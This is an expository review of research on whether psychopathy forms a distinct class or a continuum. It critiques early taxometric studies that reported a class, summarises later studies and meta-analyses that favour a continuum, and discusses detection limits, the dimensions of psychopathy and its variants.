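Marcus and colleagues found weak evidence that the raters' expectations may have affected the scores. Individual items correlated with the total score considerably more strongly than they do in the PCL-R manual, which could happen if the raters expected psychopaths to be a class. However, a sample with an unusually wide spread of offenders would also produce high correlations. A stronger reason to doubt the reported class is that Edens, Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, found no class when they applied the same combination of items to other offenders.

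The Canadian researchers also reduced the three-point item scores to yes or no, which discards information about people in the middle of the range, whose existence is in dispute. Someone who scores 1 on all 20 items has a total of 20 out of 40, but would get 0 out of 20 if each 1 counted as a no and 20 out of 20 if each counted as a yes. Guay and colleagues add that yes-or-no items weaken MAXCOV, and that when few people answer yes, the resulting skew can look like a small class. This skew is a serious concern in the schoolboy data, since most boys have done nothing very bad.

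Some of these studies relied on statistics that could not reliably distinguish a class from a continuum. For the schoolboys, Skilling and colleagues relied partly on the goodness-of-fit index, which measures how closely a class model reproduces the relationships among the indicators. Guay and colleagues cite two simulation studies in which the index separated classes from continua poorly. Either structure can produce a value well above .90, so a high value is weak evidence for a class. In the 1994 study, no simulation evidence supported several of the procedures. One of these plotted each man's probability of belonging to the class, and such a graph can show two humps even when the trait is continuous.

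Similar estimates of the size of a class from different procedures are also unreliable evidence that the class exists, though researchers used to take them as a good sign. In Marcus and colleagues' data on antisocial personality disorder in 1,146 male offenders, MAMBAC and MAXEIG both gave an average estimate of 42% for the size of the class. Yet the curve fit indices were .12 and .17, which strongly favour a continuum, so the class probably didn't exist.

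Harris, Rice and Quinsey had no simulated comparison data because nobody had the software in 1994, but the lack still affects how far one can trust their graphs. Guay and colleagues observed that the covariances in the MAXCOV analyses were low and covered a narrow range, so the apparent peaks would flatten on a longer vertical axis. The covariance of two yes-or-no items cannot exceed 0.25. A curve that climbs from 0.02 to 0.04 looks steep if the axis stops at 0.04, but looks like a slight rise if the axis goes up to 0.25. A real class with weak indicators could also produce a low peak, and without comparison curves nobody can tell whether one did. Skilling and colleagues left the sizes of the differences and covariances out of their 2002 paper, so readers couldn't even judge the scale by eye. Vasey and colleagues had no comparison curves either.

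### How mixed samples create a pseudo-taxon

The clearest demonstration of the effects mixing can have comes from outside psychopathy research. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed taxometric studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders. They also ran a Monte Carlo study, repeatedly generating artificial samples and counting the results.

The simulated data were based on a single trait that followed a bell curve, so there was no distinct class to find. Three indicators measured the trait with some random error, and anyone in the top 1% of the trait received a diagnosis. Each sample contained 1,000 people from the general population, about ten of whom would qualify for the diagnosis, and another 1,000 recruited because they had it.

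The apparent gap arises because the combined sample has far fewer people just below the cutoff for a diagnosis than above it. The cutoff, the top 1% of a bell curve, begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Only about 57 of the 1,000 people from the general population would fall between 1.5 and 2.33 standard deviations, while the combined sample has about 1,010 people beyond the cutoff.

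Toffalini and colleagues generated 1,000 such samples and averaged the CCFIs from MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode for each. The median was .88 and the lowest was .80, so the false-positive rate was 100%. They then drew samples of 2,000 from the general population alone. The median fell to .47, with 95% of samples between .40 and .58, so at least 2.5% of these samples would still have indicated a distinct class and many more were ambiguous. They attributed the ambiguity to indicators that correlate strongly even among people without a diagnosis. Such correlations are hard to avoid, because indicators that separate the top of a continuum from the rest must correlate strongly with the trait, and therefore with one another.

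The published studies in their review show a similar pattern. Researchers found a class in 20 of the 31 analyses (64.5%) where they had certainly or probably mixed their samples, and in 8 of the 54 (14.8%) where they probably had not. Mixing may not explain the whole difference, because every study of autism as a disorder involved some mixing, and autism may really be a class. Mixing also doesn't guarantee a class result, since one study of ADHD combined clinical and non-clinical adults and still found a continuum.

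Vasey and colleagues' sample has the same weakness in a milder form. It combined 283 middle-school pupils, 43 boys whom adults had referred for severe emotional, behavioural or learning problems, and 60 juvenile offenders. Guay and colleagues think this mixing may easily explain the class. It probably explains some of the result, but the sample differed from the simulation. The referred boys and offenders made up 27% of it, compared with 50% in the simulation, and they weren't selected from the top 1% for psychopathy. The reported class, at 4% to 8%, was also much smaller than these two groups combined, so it can't simply have consisted of everyone in them.

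A better test is to give the same questionnaire to a single group. Murrie and colleagues (2007), in *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class*, gave the self-report version to delinquent boys only and found a continuum. This is evidence against a distinct class, but it isn't decisive, because Guay and colleagues warn that dishonest or careless answers can make self-report scales correlate for reasons unrelated to psychopathy, which can hide a real class. Edens and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring the Taxometric Status of Psychopathy Among Youthful Offenders*, described the three earlier studies of young people as conflicting, which seems a fair summary of the evidence at that point.

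Researchers who have to combine groups can check whether the mixture has produced a false class. Marcus and colleagues drew 569 of their men from prisons and 577 from drug treatment programmes, so the prisoners might have appeared as a false class. They found that almost the same proportion of men in each group met the criteria for antisocial personality disorder (57.5% and 57.9%). They also analysed the groups separately and got the same answer as when they combined them. Guay and colleagues say that Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had also combined groups, could have done this or published a table showing which groups the members of the class came from.

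A mixed sample can also contain a real class that researchers mistake for psychopaths. Many of the men in the 1994 and 2002 studies were mentally ill, and Marcus and colleagues suggest that the tests may have picked up schizotypy, or proneness to schizophrenia. This can't explain the result for the schoolboys, who came from a single community sample. The objections to that study are the yes-or-no items, the skew and the poor index. These are good reasons to distrust its conclusion, but they don't show that the boys lay on a continuum.

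### The defence of a class

Harris, Rice and Quinsey do not seem to have published a point-by-point reply to these criticisms. They and their colleagues continued to argue on evolutionary grounds that psychopaths are a distinct type, and they added one new taxometric result.

Lalumiere summarises the evolutionary account, in which psychopaths are cheats in a population of cooperators. Cheating works while cheats are rare, because nearly everyone they meet is willing to trust them. As cheats become common, they waste more time on one another and everybody else grows warier. Natural selection could therefore maintain a small minority of cheats indefinitely, if they could move between groups and catching them took a lot of effort. Linda Mealey proposed a version of this theory in *Primary sociopathy (psychopathy) is a type, secondary is not* and welcomed the evidence for a discrete type as support.

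Harris, Rice and Quinsey's finding supports Mealey's theory less than it seems to. In her theory, cheats can exploit people because they lack love, anxiety and guilt, so a distinct class should appear in the checklist's emotional items. The three researchers reported a class in the antisocial items.

Harris, Rice and colleagues (2007), in *Coercive and precocious sexuality as a fundamental aspect of psychopathy*, extended the theory to sexual behaviour. They reasoned that a strategy of cheating should involve early, frequent and coercive sex. Among 512 sex offenders, they found five such variables that formed a new factor and correlated with both factors of the PCL-R. Taxometric tests indicated a natural break in the new factor. The prediction could have failed, so the result gives the theory some support. But a group of sex offenders may well contain distinct kinds of offender for reasons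 unrelated to psychopathy, and the break was again in conduct.

In *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* (2013), Krupp, Sewall, Harris and colleagues defended the broader idea that psychopathy is an evolved strategy and not a malfunction. They argued that psychopaths show none of the usual signs of disturbed development, such as brain injury or complications at birth. They also cited their earlier finding that violent offenders with higher PCL-R scores tended to have victims less closely related to them, as one would expect if psychopaths spare their kin. If they are right, psychopathy may not be a disorder, but it could still be a continuum. Their finding about relatives is a correlation with the PCL-R score, and it would fit a continuum just as well.

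## Studies that found a continuum

The first taxometric studies to find a continuum in psychopathy appeared while other researchers were still reporting classes. Guay and Knight (2003) gave a long questionnaire about personality, childhood and sexual behaviour to 330 sex offenders, 155 other criminals and 93 people from the community. Marcus, John and Edens gave a different questionnaire to 309 inmates of jails and prisons for *A taxometric analysis of psychopathic personality* (2004). Neither study found any sign of a class, which went against much of the published evidence. A 2003 review by Haslam had concluded that antisocial personality disorder was probably a category, as Marcus and colleagues noted in their 2006 paper.

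Nearly every study since then has also found a continuum. *Child molestation and psychopathy* (Walters, Knight and colleagues, 2016) found one among sex offenders. *A taxometric investigation of psychopathy in women* (2018), by the four researchers who had run the largest study of male prisoners, found one among female offenders. *Análise taxométrica da psicopatia em uma amostra comunitária* (Cordeiro, 2017), a Brazilian master's thesis, found one in the general public, as did *I'll teach you differences* (Tran, Bertl and colleagues, 2018). Herpers and colleagues (2017) found one among Dutch children and adolescents. The table lists these and the other important studies, with CCFIs for three.

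| Study | People tested | Measure | Procedures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guay and Knight (2003) | 578 sex offenders, other criminals and community members | questionnaire | MAMBAC, MAXCOV, MAXEIG | continuum |
| Marcus and colleagues (2004) | 309 inmates | questionnaire | MAMBAC, MAXEIG, L-Mode | continuum |
| *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath* (2006) | 876 inmates and drug-treatment patients | PCL-R | several | continuum |
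| Marcus and colleagues (2006) | 1,146 male offenders | interview and questionnaire on antisocial personality disorder | MAMBAC, MAXEIG, L-Mode | continuum (.12, .17) |
| Guay and colleagues (2007) | 4,865 male offenders | PCL-R | MAMBAC, MAXEIG, L-Mode | continuum (.272, .265) |
| *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class* (2007) | delinquent boys | youth checklist (757 boys), questionnaire (489) | MAMBAC, MAXEIG, L-Mode | continuum |
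| Levenson scale in US federal prisons (2008) | 1,972 male and female inmates | questionnaire | MAMBAC, MAXSLOPE, MAXEIG, L-Mode | continuum |
| Walters and colleagues (2016) | up to 1,404 sex offenders | psychopathy scores | MAMBAC, MAXCOV, L-Mode | continuum |
| Cordeiro (2017) | Brazilian community sample | several questionnaires | MAMBAC, MAXEIG, L-Mode | continuum |
| Herpers and colleagues (2017) | 979 Dutch children and adolescents | callous-unemotional traits | several, with CCFI | continuum |
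| *A taxometric investigation of psychopathy in women* (2018) | 1,218 female offenders | PCL-R | several | continuum |
| Tran and colleagues (2018) | 2,463 men and women | questionnaires on "dark" traits | several | mostly continuum, with one class among men |
| Kliem and colleagues (2021) | 3,878 German ninth graders | questionnaire on callous-unemotional traits | MAMBAC, MAXEIG, L-Mode | continuum (.285 to .316) |

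### Retesting the Psychopathy Checklist

Edens and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find the 1994 class again. In *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, they analysed PCL-R ratings of 876 people in prison or court-ordered residential drug treatment. Guay and colleagues report that the team tried three sets of indicators: the four facets, the combination of items that had produced a class in 1994, and the eight items that correlated most strongly with the total score in the new sample. The team found no evidence of a class. If the 1994 class were real, the same items should have revealed it in any new group of offenders that contained enough of its members.

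The 1994 sample came from a maximum-security institution and included many mentally ill men, whereas the project that recruited the 876 excluded anyone taking medication for active symptoms of psychosis. If the earlier tests had picked up proneness to schizophrenia, as critics suspected, the class should have disappeared in the later sample. But a defender of the class could reply that it disappeared because ordinary prisons and drug programmes hold fewer extreme psychopaths.

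The 1,146 men in the 2006 study of antisocial personality disorder came from the same project and include all 876 people from the other study. The two samples therefore aren't independent, although the studies measure somewhat different things. Marcus and colleagues found that scores for the disorder correlated at .63 with PCL-R totals, so the two measures share about 40% of their variance.

That study had close to ideal conditions for finding a class of antisocial men. Taxometric tests work best when about half the sample belongs to the class, and 58% of the men met the diagnostic criteria. These men differed from the rest by an average of 1.33 standard deviations on each indicator, and the indicators correlated at only .18 and .13 within the two groups. Even so, the CCFIs strongly favoured a continuum. Because an interviewer's expectations might affect the ratings, the researchers also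 analysed the men's own answers to a true-or-false questionnaire, and those answers pointed to a continuum too.

Guay and colleagues ran the largest study. They combined 15 samples of male prisoners from Canada and the United States, and used only ratings based on both an interview and each man's files. They dropped 543 of the original 5,408 men because they lacked a rating for at least one item, which left 4,865. They tested the four facet scores together, then the separate items within each facet, and finally the items within each broader factor. The table gives the CCFIs for the full sample.

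| Indicators | MAMBAC | MAXEIG |
|---|---|---|
| Four facet scores together | .272 | .265 |
| Affective items | .132 | .291 |
| Interpersonal items | .220 | .194 |
| Lifestyle items | .429 | .340 |
| Antisocial items | .420 | .537 |
| Factor 1 items (affective and interpersonal) | .407 | .424 |
| Factor 2 items (lifestyle and antisocial) | .500 | .386 |

The first row gives the main result, because facet scores are finer measures than single items and the four together cover the whole of psychopathy. Both values in that row clearly favour a continuum, as does the L-Mode graph. The interpersonal items also gave low values, as did the affective items, which cover lack of remorse and empathy. This study's evidence for a continuum is therefore particularly good for callousness.

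The evidence for a continuum is weaker for antisocial conduct. The antisocial items gave .537 in one analysis and averaged .479 across the two, which is in the ambiguous range. The Factor 2 items gave .500 in one analysis. Guay and colleagues still concluded that conduct was continuous, because none of the curves had the peak that a class should produce and the rest of their evidence supported a continuum. This seems reasonable, but a clearer result would have been more useful here than anywhere else in the table, because the 1994 class had appeared in these same Factor 2 items.

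The weak results may partly reflect the coarseness of single items, but that can't fully explain them, because the affective items are just as coarse. The study of antisocial personality disorder makes up for much of this weakness. Its main indicators each combined several items about conduct, and they favoured a continuum about as strongly as anything in this literature.

Guay and colleagues repeated their analyses in six subsamples, chosen by security level, ethnicity and membership of the Canadian federal sample. When they analyzed the four facet scores together, every CCFI was below .46. For the affective items, 11 of the 12 values were below .45, and the other was .543. For Factor 1 as a whole, four of the 12 values were above .55, the usual threshold for a class, and the highest was .606. Guay and colleagues describe the subsample results as consistent with those for the full sample,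 which is fair for the facet scores but generous for Factor 1. Smaller samples and three-point items make individual values noisy, so it would be a mistake to infer a hidden class from those four values, but they do make the case for a continuum weaker for Factor 1 than for the facet scores.

The estimated size of the supposed class is another reason to doubt that the class exists. Estimates from the facet scores placed 54% of the prisoners in it with MAMBAC and 66% with MAXEIG, although only 19% scored 30 or more on the checklist. The corresponding estimates were similar for data simulated without a class (54% and 62%), and were 65% and 43% for data simulated with one.

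The 2018 study of 1,218 female offenders used the same four facets and also found a continuum. The researchers inferred that any cutoff on the PCL-R is arbitrary. Walters, Gray and colleagues (2007) reported a continuum in the Screening Version, a shorter form of the PCL-R.

Walters and colleagues tested three overlapping groups of sex offenders: 188 with child victims outside their own families, a broader group of 555, and a mixed group of 1,404. Psychopathy was continuous in all three, although the smallest group was below the usual minimum sample size of 300. Harris and colleagues claim that coercive and precocious sexuality marks a natural break among sex offenders. If that break separated psychopaths from everyone else, one would expect it to appear in psychopathy scores too, and it did not. However, a test of psychopathy scores can't rule out a class defined by sexual conduct alone.

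A fairly small group of researchers produced much of this evidence. Raymond Knight co-wrote the studies of 2003, 2007, 2016 and 2018, and David Marcus and John Edens worked together on several others. Ruscio, who co-wrote the 2007 study, also helped develop the CCFI. This overlap doesn't make the results wrong, but researchers who choose the same methods could repeat the same mistake. That makes the few studies from Austria, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands more valuable.

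### Questionnaires, in prison and outside it

Questionnaires avoid the bias of raters who expect to find psychopaths, but dishonest or careless answers can hide a real class. A continuum found only with questionnaires would therefore be doubtful. In psychopathy research, however, studies using questionnaires and studies using interviews have both found a continuum.

The study of 309 inmates used the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, which Scott Lilienfeld and a colleague had designed to measure the personality traits behind psychopathy. That sample only just meets the usual minimum, and a class of psychopaths would need to include about one inmate in six to reach the recommended 50 people. The Levenson scale, a short questionnaire that separates callousness from impulsive antisocial behaviour, has had a stronger test, with 1,972 federal inmates. A class making up 10% of that sample would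 contain nearly 200 people. Four procedures all favoured a continuum, including MAXSLOPE, which tests for a point where the relationship between two indicators becomes unusually steep.

Guay and Knight studied 578 people, including sex offenders, other criminals and members of the community. Mixing groups like these tends to create a false class, so finding none is stronger evidence for a continuum. However, biased answers to the questionnaire could have hidden a real class.

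Studies of the general public are important because prisons contain few of the successful psychopaths whom Cleckley described. Cordeiro used several questionnaires, including measures of impulsiveness, self-control and callous-unemotional traits. The results favoured a continuum for each questionnaire and for their average. But a community sample isn't a strong test for a rare class. If one adult in a hundred is a psychopath, even the 2,463 people whom Tran and colleagues tested would include only about 25. Studies of the public therefore show that ordinary variation in psychopathic traits is continuous, but the case against a small separate class at the top of the range depends mostly on studies of offenders.

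Tran and colleagues studied psychopathy alongside narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people coldly for one's own ends. They analysed each trait and its components separately for men and women. Most results favoured a continuum. The exception was the Dark Core, their name for what all four traits have in common. It appeared to be a class among men but a continuum among women. The men in this class were younger than the others and scored high on every dark trait.

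This is the most interesting result against a continuum outside the older studies, and it is worth replicating, though it may well fail to replicate. With so many traits, components and groups to test, an occasional class is likely to appear by chance. Uniformly high scores could also come from young men who exaggerated their own nastiness. Even if the class is real, it would consist of generally unpleasant men, and the same study found that psychopathy itself was mostly continuous.

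### Children and adolescents

Most studies of young people have found a continuum too. In *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class*, Murrie and colleagues analysed checklist ratings of 757 delinquent boys and questionnaire answers from 489. All three procedures favoured a continuum for both measures. The checklist result counters the concern that dishonest answers had hidden a class in the questionnaire data. Kliem and colleagues also cite Edens and colleagues (2011), who studied young offenders, and Walters (2014), who studied delinquent boys, as evidence for a continuum. Kliem and other colleagues had earlier found a continuum in the disruptive behaviour of preschool children.

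The studies above measured psychopathy or bad behaviour in general. Two others tested callous-unemotional traits specifically. Herpers and colleagues obtained CCFIs that favoured a continuum among their 979 Dutch participants, but Kliem and colleagues point out serious gaps in the paper. It does not describe the indicators, show that they met the method's requirements, give the assumed size of the class, or report separate results for boys and girls. Readers can't tell whether the test had a fair chance of finding a class, so the study adds only a little support for a continuum.

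Kliem and colleagues' own survey is the most direct test of callousness. In 2015, pupils with an average age of just under 15 filled in the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits anonymously in class. They rated how well each of its 24 statements described them, from 0 ("not at all true") to 3 ("definitely true"). Psychologists disagree about how to group the statements, so the researchers tried four groupings. Two used three subscales (uncaring, unemotional and callous), and two added a fourth for carelessness.

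Every way of grouping the questions favoured a continuum. The averages were .285 to .316 for the full sample, .313 to .376 for boys and .248 to .359 for girls. Only one of the 36 results from individual procedures reached the ambiguous range, a MAMBAC value of .496 for girls. A class that depended on one grouping of the questions, or that existed only among boys, should have shown up in at least one of these results.

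The paper appears to contain a copying error. The two arrangements with three subscales have the same CCFIs for the full sample to three decimal places, even though one leaves out two of the statements and the results for boys and girls differ. The conclusion doesn't depend on these figures, since the other two arrangements gave CCFIs of .292 and .285.

Another important limitation is that the survey relied entirely on adolescents' self-reports, and callous pupils may have understated their callousness or enjoyed exaggerating it. The survey also sampled ordinary schools. The smallest group that the researchers simulated was 2.5% of the sample, or about 97 pupils, so the results are weaker evidence about a group as rare as one pupil in 200. Kliem and colleagues recommend further studies using teachers' and parents' reports, especially of adolescents with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for serious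 and repeated bad behaviour.

For that diagnosis, the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, lets clinicians add the label "with limited prosocial emotions" if a young person has at least two of four signs: lack of remorse, lack of empathy, lack of concern about performance and shallow emotion. If these traits form a continuum, no natural boundary separates young people with one sign from those with two. Clinicians can still use the threshold, but they need to justify it by showing that it helps predict something useful, such as who will respond to treatment.

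### The pooled evidence

A meta-analysis by Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2012) helps show whether psychopathy is unusual among psychological traits. It covered 311 taxometric findings from 177 articles. The original researchers had reported a class in 38.9% of the findings. After allowing for study features that made finding a class more likely, including generally poor quality, the reviewers estimated the true rate at 14.0%. Researchers found classes significantly less often for personality disorders than for some other subjects.

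Haslam and colleagues updated this work in 2020. Many more studies now reported a CCFI, so they could pool the index itself instead of counting the studies' conclusions. They analysed 317 findings and estimated an overall CCFI of .40 (95% confidence interval .37 to .42). The estimate was .30 (.25 to .36) for the group of personality disorders that includes psychopathy and antisocial, borderline, narcissistic and paranoid personality disorder. The group's simple average CCFI was the lowest of the 11 groups of mental disorders. The paper gives no separate figure for psychopathy, so the .30 shows only that this group of disorders tends to be continuous.

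One of the 35 findings in the group favoured a class. It may be Tran and colleagues' Dark Core, or it may come from Kerridge, Saha and Hasin (2014), who reported classes for antisocial personality disorder and conduct disorder in the general population. Kerridge and colleagues' result is an exception to the trend, and it again concerns diagnoses based mainly on conduct. Similarly, in another of the meta-analysis's groups, which includes criminal lifestyle, bullying, problem gambling and explosive anger, four of the 15 findings favoured a class, and the confidence interval included .50. A few kinds of troublesome behaviour may well form natural classes, even if callousness does not.

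Haslam and colleagues also compared studies that used the simulated-data index with studies that did not. After they excluded 24 ambiguous findings, 240 of the 293 findings with the index (82%) supported a continuum, compared with 78 of the 185 without it (42%).

These percentages help to interpret their claim that studies with the index are 4.88 times as likely to find a continuum. The figure makes sense only as a ratio of odds, adjusted for the subject of the research, because a probability 4.88 times as high as 42% would be more than 100%. Studies with the index found a continuum about twice as often as studies without it, which is still a large difference.

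The difference was larger for the personality disorders that include psychopathy, where five of the eight findings made without the index favoured a class, compared with one of the 35 made with it. The five probably include some of the studies by Harris, Skilling and Vasey. Eight findings are too few for a precise comparison, and newer studies differ from older ones in more than their use of simulations. But if psychopaths were a class, studies with better methods should have found it more often, and they found it less often.

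Haslam and colleagues considered whether the newer studies might have missed a small class because their samples contained too few of its members. Results have become more dimensional as samples have grown over the years, and larger samples gave slightly lower CCFIs. In research on mental disorders, average CCFIs were almost the same in community samples (.410) and clinical samples (.401), even though clinical samples should contain far more members of any class. These are good arguments against a general failure to detect small classes, but they are weaker for psychopathy because the averages cover many different disorders.

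In this meta-analysis, studies that combined two groups had about the same CCFIs as studies that did not, whereas Toffalini and colleagues' simulation of mixed samples produced a false class every time. The results are compatible because the simulation added only people from the extreme top of the range, which left a gap below them. Combining medium-security and maximum-security prisoners leaves no such gap. In any case, mixing tends to create classes, so it can't explain why so many studies of offenders found a continuum.

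Marcus and colleagues cite two studies that used latent class and latent trait models, rather than taxometrics, to compare how well groups and graded traits account for people's answers. Both favoured a continuum, one for antisocial personality disorder and the other for a wider range of impulsive and antisocial problems.

Researchers have published little taxometric work on psychopathy since 2021, perhaps partly because many consider the matter settled. Kliem and colleagues' survey seems to be the most recent test of callous-unemotional traits. Haslam and colleagues advised in 2020 that further taxometric studies of abnormal personality would have little value. Researchers still use the method, and Toffalini and colleagues published their review of autism, ADHD and language disorders in October 2026.

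More recently, researchers have instead looked for subgroups among people with psychopathic traits. In *Comparing Psychopathy Subgroups Based on Restricted and Unrestricted Offender Samples*, Graupman, Miller and Kosson (2025) used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. They suggest that a group they call explosive psychopathy may be easier to identify among highly psychopathic offenders than in a representative sample of offenders. Such groups can be useful descriptions, but finding them is not evidence that psychopaths differ in kind from everyone else, because latent class analysis can also divide a continuum into groups.

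## What a continuum result does not settle

A low CCFI means that a set of measurements fits a continuum better than it fits two classes. There could still be a class that differs in something nobody measured, or one too small for the tests to detect. The index also doesn't show how many dimensions there are, or whether conduct changes smoothly along them.

### Whether the ratings could hide a class

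PCL-R items mostly describe how a person has treated others over many years. Guay and colleagues concede that such behaviour may be too remote from its biological causes to reveal a class. Suppose some people have a fault in the circuit that responds to other people's fear. Their upbringing, intelligence and opportunities would also affect their behaviour, which a rater would then have to judge. They might score anywhere from 15 to 35, and many people without the fault would score in the same range.

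Guay and colleagues suggested trying indicators closer to the cause, such as how much a threat strengthens a person's startle reflex. Walters, Ermer, Knight and Kiehl used measures of grey matter, the tissue that holds most of the brain's nerve-cell bodies, in selected regions that deal with emotion. They took these measures from structural MRI scans of 254 men in medium- and maximum-security prisons and 191 boys in maximum security. MAMBAC, MAXCOV and L-Mode all favoured a continuum in both samples, and still did when the researchers added psychopathy ratings to the brain measures.

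This is a useful reply to the objection, since a class hidden by messy behaviour should be easier to see in the brain. But the test was fairly weak, because both samples were below the usual minimum of 300 and the indicators may not have separated psychopaths from other people well enough. De Brito, McDonald and colleagues report in *Cortical and subcortical gray matter volume in psychopathy* that studies of grey matter volume have produced inconsistent results and few replications. The seven studies in their group comparison had about 20 psychopaths and 20 controls each. A study of that size would detect a difference of 1.25 standard deviations, the recommended minimum for a taxometric indicator, about 97% of the time in a single chosen region. The figure is lower for studies that search the whole brain, because they use stricter thresholds. Even so, if any region separated psychopaths from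 other people that well, the studies should agree more than they do.

Some evidence points the other way. *Gray matter correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population* compares two sets of brain studies and concludes that the correlates differ "by kind, not by degree". If that is right, impulsive psychopaths are not just at the far end of ordinary impulsivity. However, the studies of the general population used a questionnaire about impulsivity, while the studies of psychopathy used Factor 2 of the PCL-R, which also covers other things. The brain correlates could differ for that reason alone. Both sets of studies are small, and the results within each are mixed. The comparison also provides little evidence about callousness, because it only concerns impulsivity.

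Even a perfect continuum in behaviour wouldn't show that every component behind it varies by degree. Guay and colleagues note that intelligence scores can vary continuously even when distinct genotypes contribute to them, and they cite a theory in which impulsivity alone depends on at least four brain systems. If each of four systems could only work or fail, there would be 16 combinations, and differences in experience could easily blur them into a smooth range.

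### Whether a class could be too rare to find

A class that made up 0.5% of the population would have about 20 members in a random sample of 4,000. The usual minimum is 50, which would take a sample of 10,000. In their survey of nearly 4,000 pupils, Kliem and colleagues provisionally assumed a class about 16 times as large as this one.

A rare class would produce only a faint signal in MAXCOV. If a researcher divides 4,000 people into the usual 50 overlapping windows, each window contains about 680 people. Even if all 20 members of the class were in the top window, they would make up only 3% of it. If the class and everyone else were two standard deviations apart on each indicator, mixing the two groups would add 0.11 to the covariance in that window, compared with 1.00 in a window split evenly between them. A gap of four standard deviations would add 0.46, so a rare class might still be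 visible if its members were extreme enough. MAMBAC's last cut, which can leave as few as 25 people above it, would isolate a rare class better, but less reliably.

Haslam and colleagues found that results became more dimensional as samples grew, and that larger samples did not give higher CCFIs. This is good evidence that researchers haven't missed many classes of 5% or 10%, but much weaker evidence about a class of 0.5%. The median sample in the literature they reviewed was about 965 people, which would include roughly five members of such a class, and doubling it would add only five more. They also point out that researchers who use the method know how large a sample a rare class requires, but this doesn't help a researcher who can't afford 10,000 participants. Their comparison of clinical and community samples is more relevant because clinics concentrate rare cases, but the comparison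 pools many disorders.

Prison studies give the best reason to doubt that a small class of psychopaths has been missed. Among the 4,865 offenders whom Guay and colleagues studied, a class that made up 2% of prisoners would have had 97 members. That is below the recommended 10% of the sample, but Toffalini and colleagues say that the number of members matters more than their share, so large samples partly compensate. A class of psychopaths could more easily have escaped detection if its members were rare in prison too. They might be the successful psychopaths whom Cleckley described, or people with some very unusual fault whom nobody has studied in sufficient numbers. Nobody can rule out such a class with the present data, but it has never shown up, so we shouldn't assume that it exists either.

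### How many dimensions there are

A finding that psychopathy is dimensional leaves open how many dimensions it has. The simulated continuum in Guay and colleagues' study could have several, and they point out that rejecting a distinct class does not establish any particular dimensional model. A separate analysis of the same offenders supported more than one dimension.

Psychologists disagree about which dimensions to use. One popular scheme is the triarchic model, which Christopher Patrick and colleagues developed. It divides psychopathy into three traits:

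- **Boldness** is social confidence, calmness under stress and a taste for danger.
- **Meanness** is a lack of concern for others and a readiness to exploit them.
- **Disinhibition** is poor control of impulses and a failure to plan ahead.

A bomb disposal officer might be very bold without being mean or disinhibited, and probably nobody would call this person a psychopath. Of these three traits, meanness is the closest to callousness.

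Dickison and Sellbom (2025, *Operationalizing Psychopathy Through a Multi-Method Approach*) studied 250 members of the public, including extra people with psychopathic traits. They combined clinicians' ratings with questionnaires and found four factors: boldness, disinhibition, affective traits and interpersonal traits. The interpersonal factor did not help predict other measures once they accounted for boldness and the affective factor. Three dimensions may therefore be enough, although testing other outcomes could change that.

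When a trait has several dimensions, people with the same total score can be very different. Here are two imaginary men who each score 24 on the PCL-R.

| Facet | Maximum | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Affective | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Lifestyle | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Antisocial | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 36, plus 4 for the two other items | 24 | 24 |

The first man is charming and remorseless but has mostly stayed out of trouble. The second is reckless and has a long record, but he has some empathy and guilt. Totals other than 24 can also cover very different people. About 8.5 million patterns of item scores add up to exactly 30.

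Ordinary personality traits show the same thing. Guay and colleagues describe work by Donald Lynam, who compared psychopathy with the five broad traits that many personality psychologists use. Psychopaths were low on every part of agreeableness. But within neuroticism, they were low in anxiety and self-consciousness and high in angry hostility and impulsiveness, so an overall neuroticism score would hide much of what is distinctive about them.

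If callousness, fearlessness and impulsiveness vary separately, it isn't clear what "slightly more psychopathic" means. An agent could have slightly less concern for others and normal self-control, or normal concern and very little fear. Even if each trait varies smoothly, some combinations might be far more dangerous than others with the same total score.

### Variants of psychopathy

Clinicians have described two variants of psychopathy. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman distinguished primary psychopaths, who lack the capacity for love and guilt, from secondary psychopaths, who behave similarly because of some other disturbance. Researchers later looked for these variants with cluster analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar scores.

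Guay and colleagues regard a 2004 study by Brian Hicks and colleagues as the best demonstration. Hicks's team sorted prisoners with high PCL-R scores by their answers to a personality questionnaire and found two groups. The "stable" group resisted stress, took risks and formed few attachments. The "aggressive" group was angry and poorly controlled. Graupman and colleagues describe another study, in which Mark Olver and colleagues used PCL-R facet scores to sort offenders with total scores of 25 or more into a primary group, with higher interpersonal and affective scores, and a secondary group, with higher antisocial scores. The secondary group had a higher risk of violence before treatment but a similar risk afterward.

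Guay and colleagues raise the possibility that mixing such variants hides a class. Suppose that primary psychopaths are a class and secondary psychopaths are the top of a continuum. Both groups get high total scores, so the secondary psychopaths could fill the gap that would otherwise separate primary psychopaths from everyone else. To check, they suggest using an anxiety questionnaire to remove either the more anxious or the less anxious psychopaths, then running the taxometric tests on everyone who remains.

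The variants are weak evidence for classes, because cluster analysis produces groups even when there are none. It looks for divisions that leave people within each group as similar as possible. If you cut a bell curve in half at its average, the variance within each half is 36% of the original. The best division into three reduces it to 19%, and the best division into four to 12%. Each added division makes the people within a group more alike, although the curve has no natural breaks. Toffalini and colleagues point out that clustering imposes categories instead of testing for them, and that common methods find too many clusters in simulations with realistic data.

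Latent profile analysis is more sophisticated because it compares how well different numbers of groups fit the data. But the usual version assumes that scores on different measures are unrelated within each group. If a continuous trait raises both callousness and manipulativeness, the model can only account for the correlation by dividing people into low and high groups.

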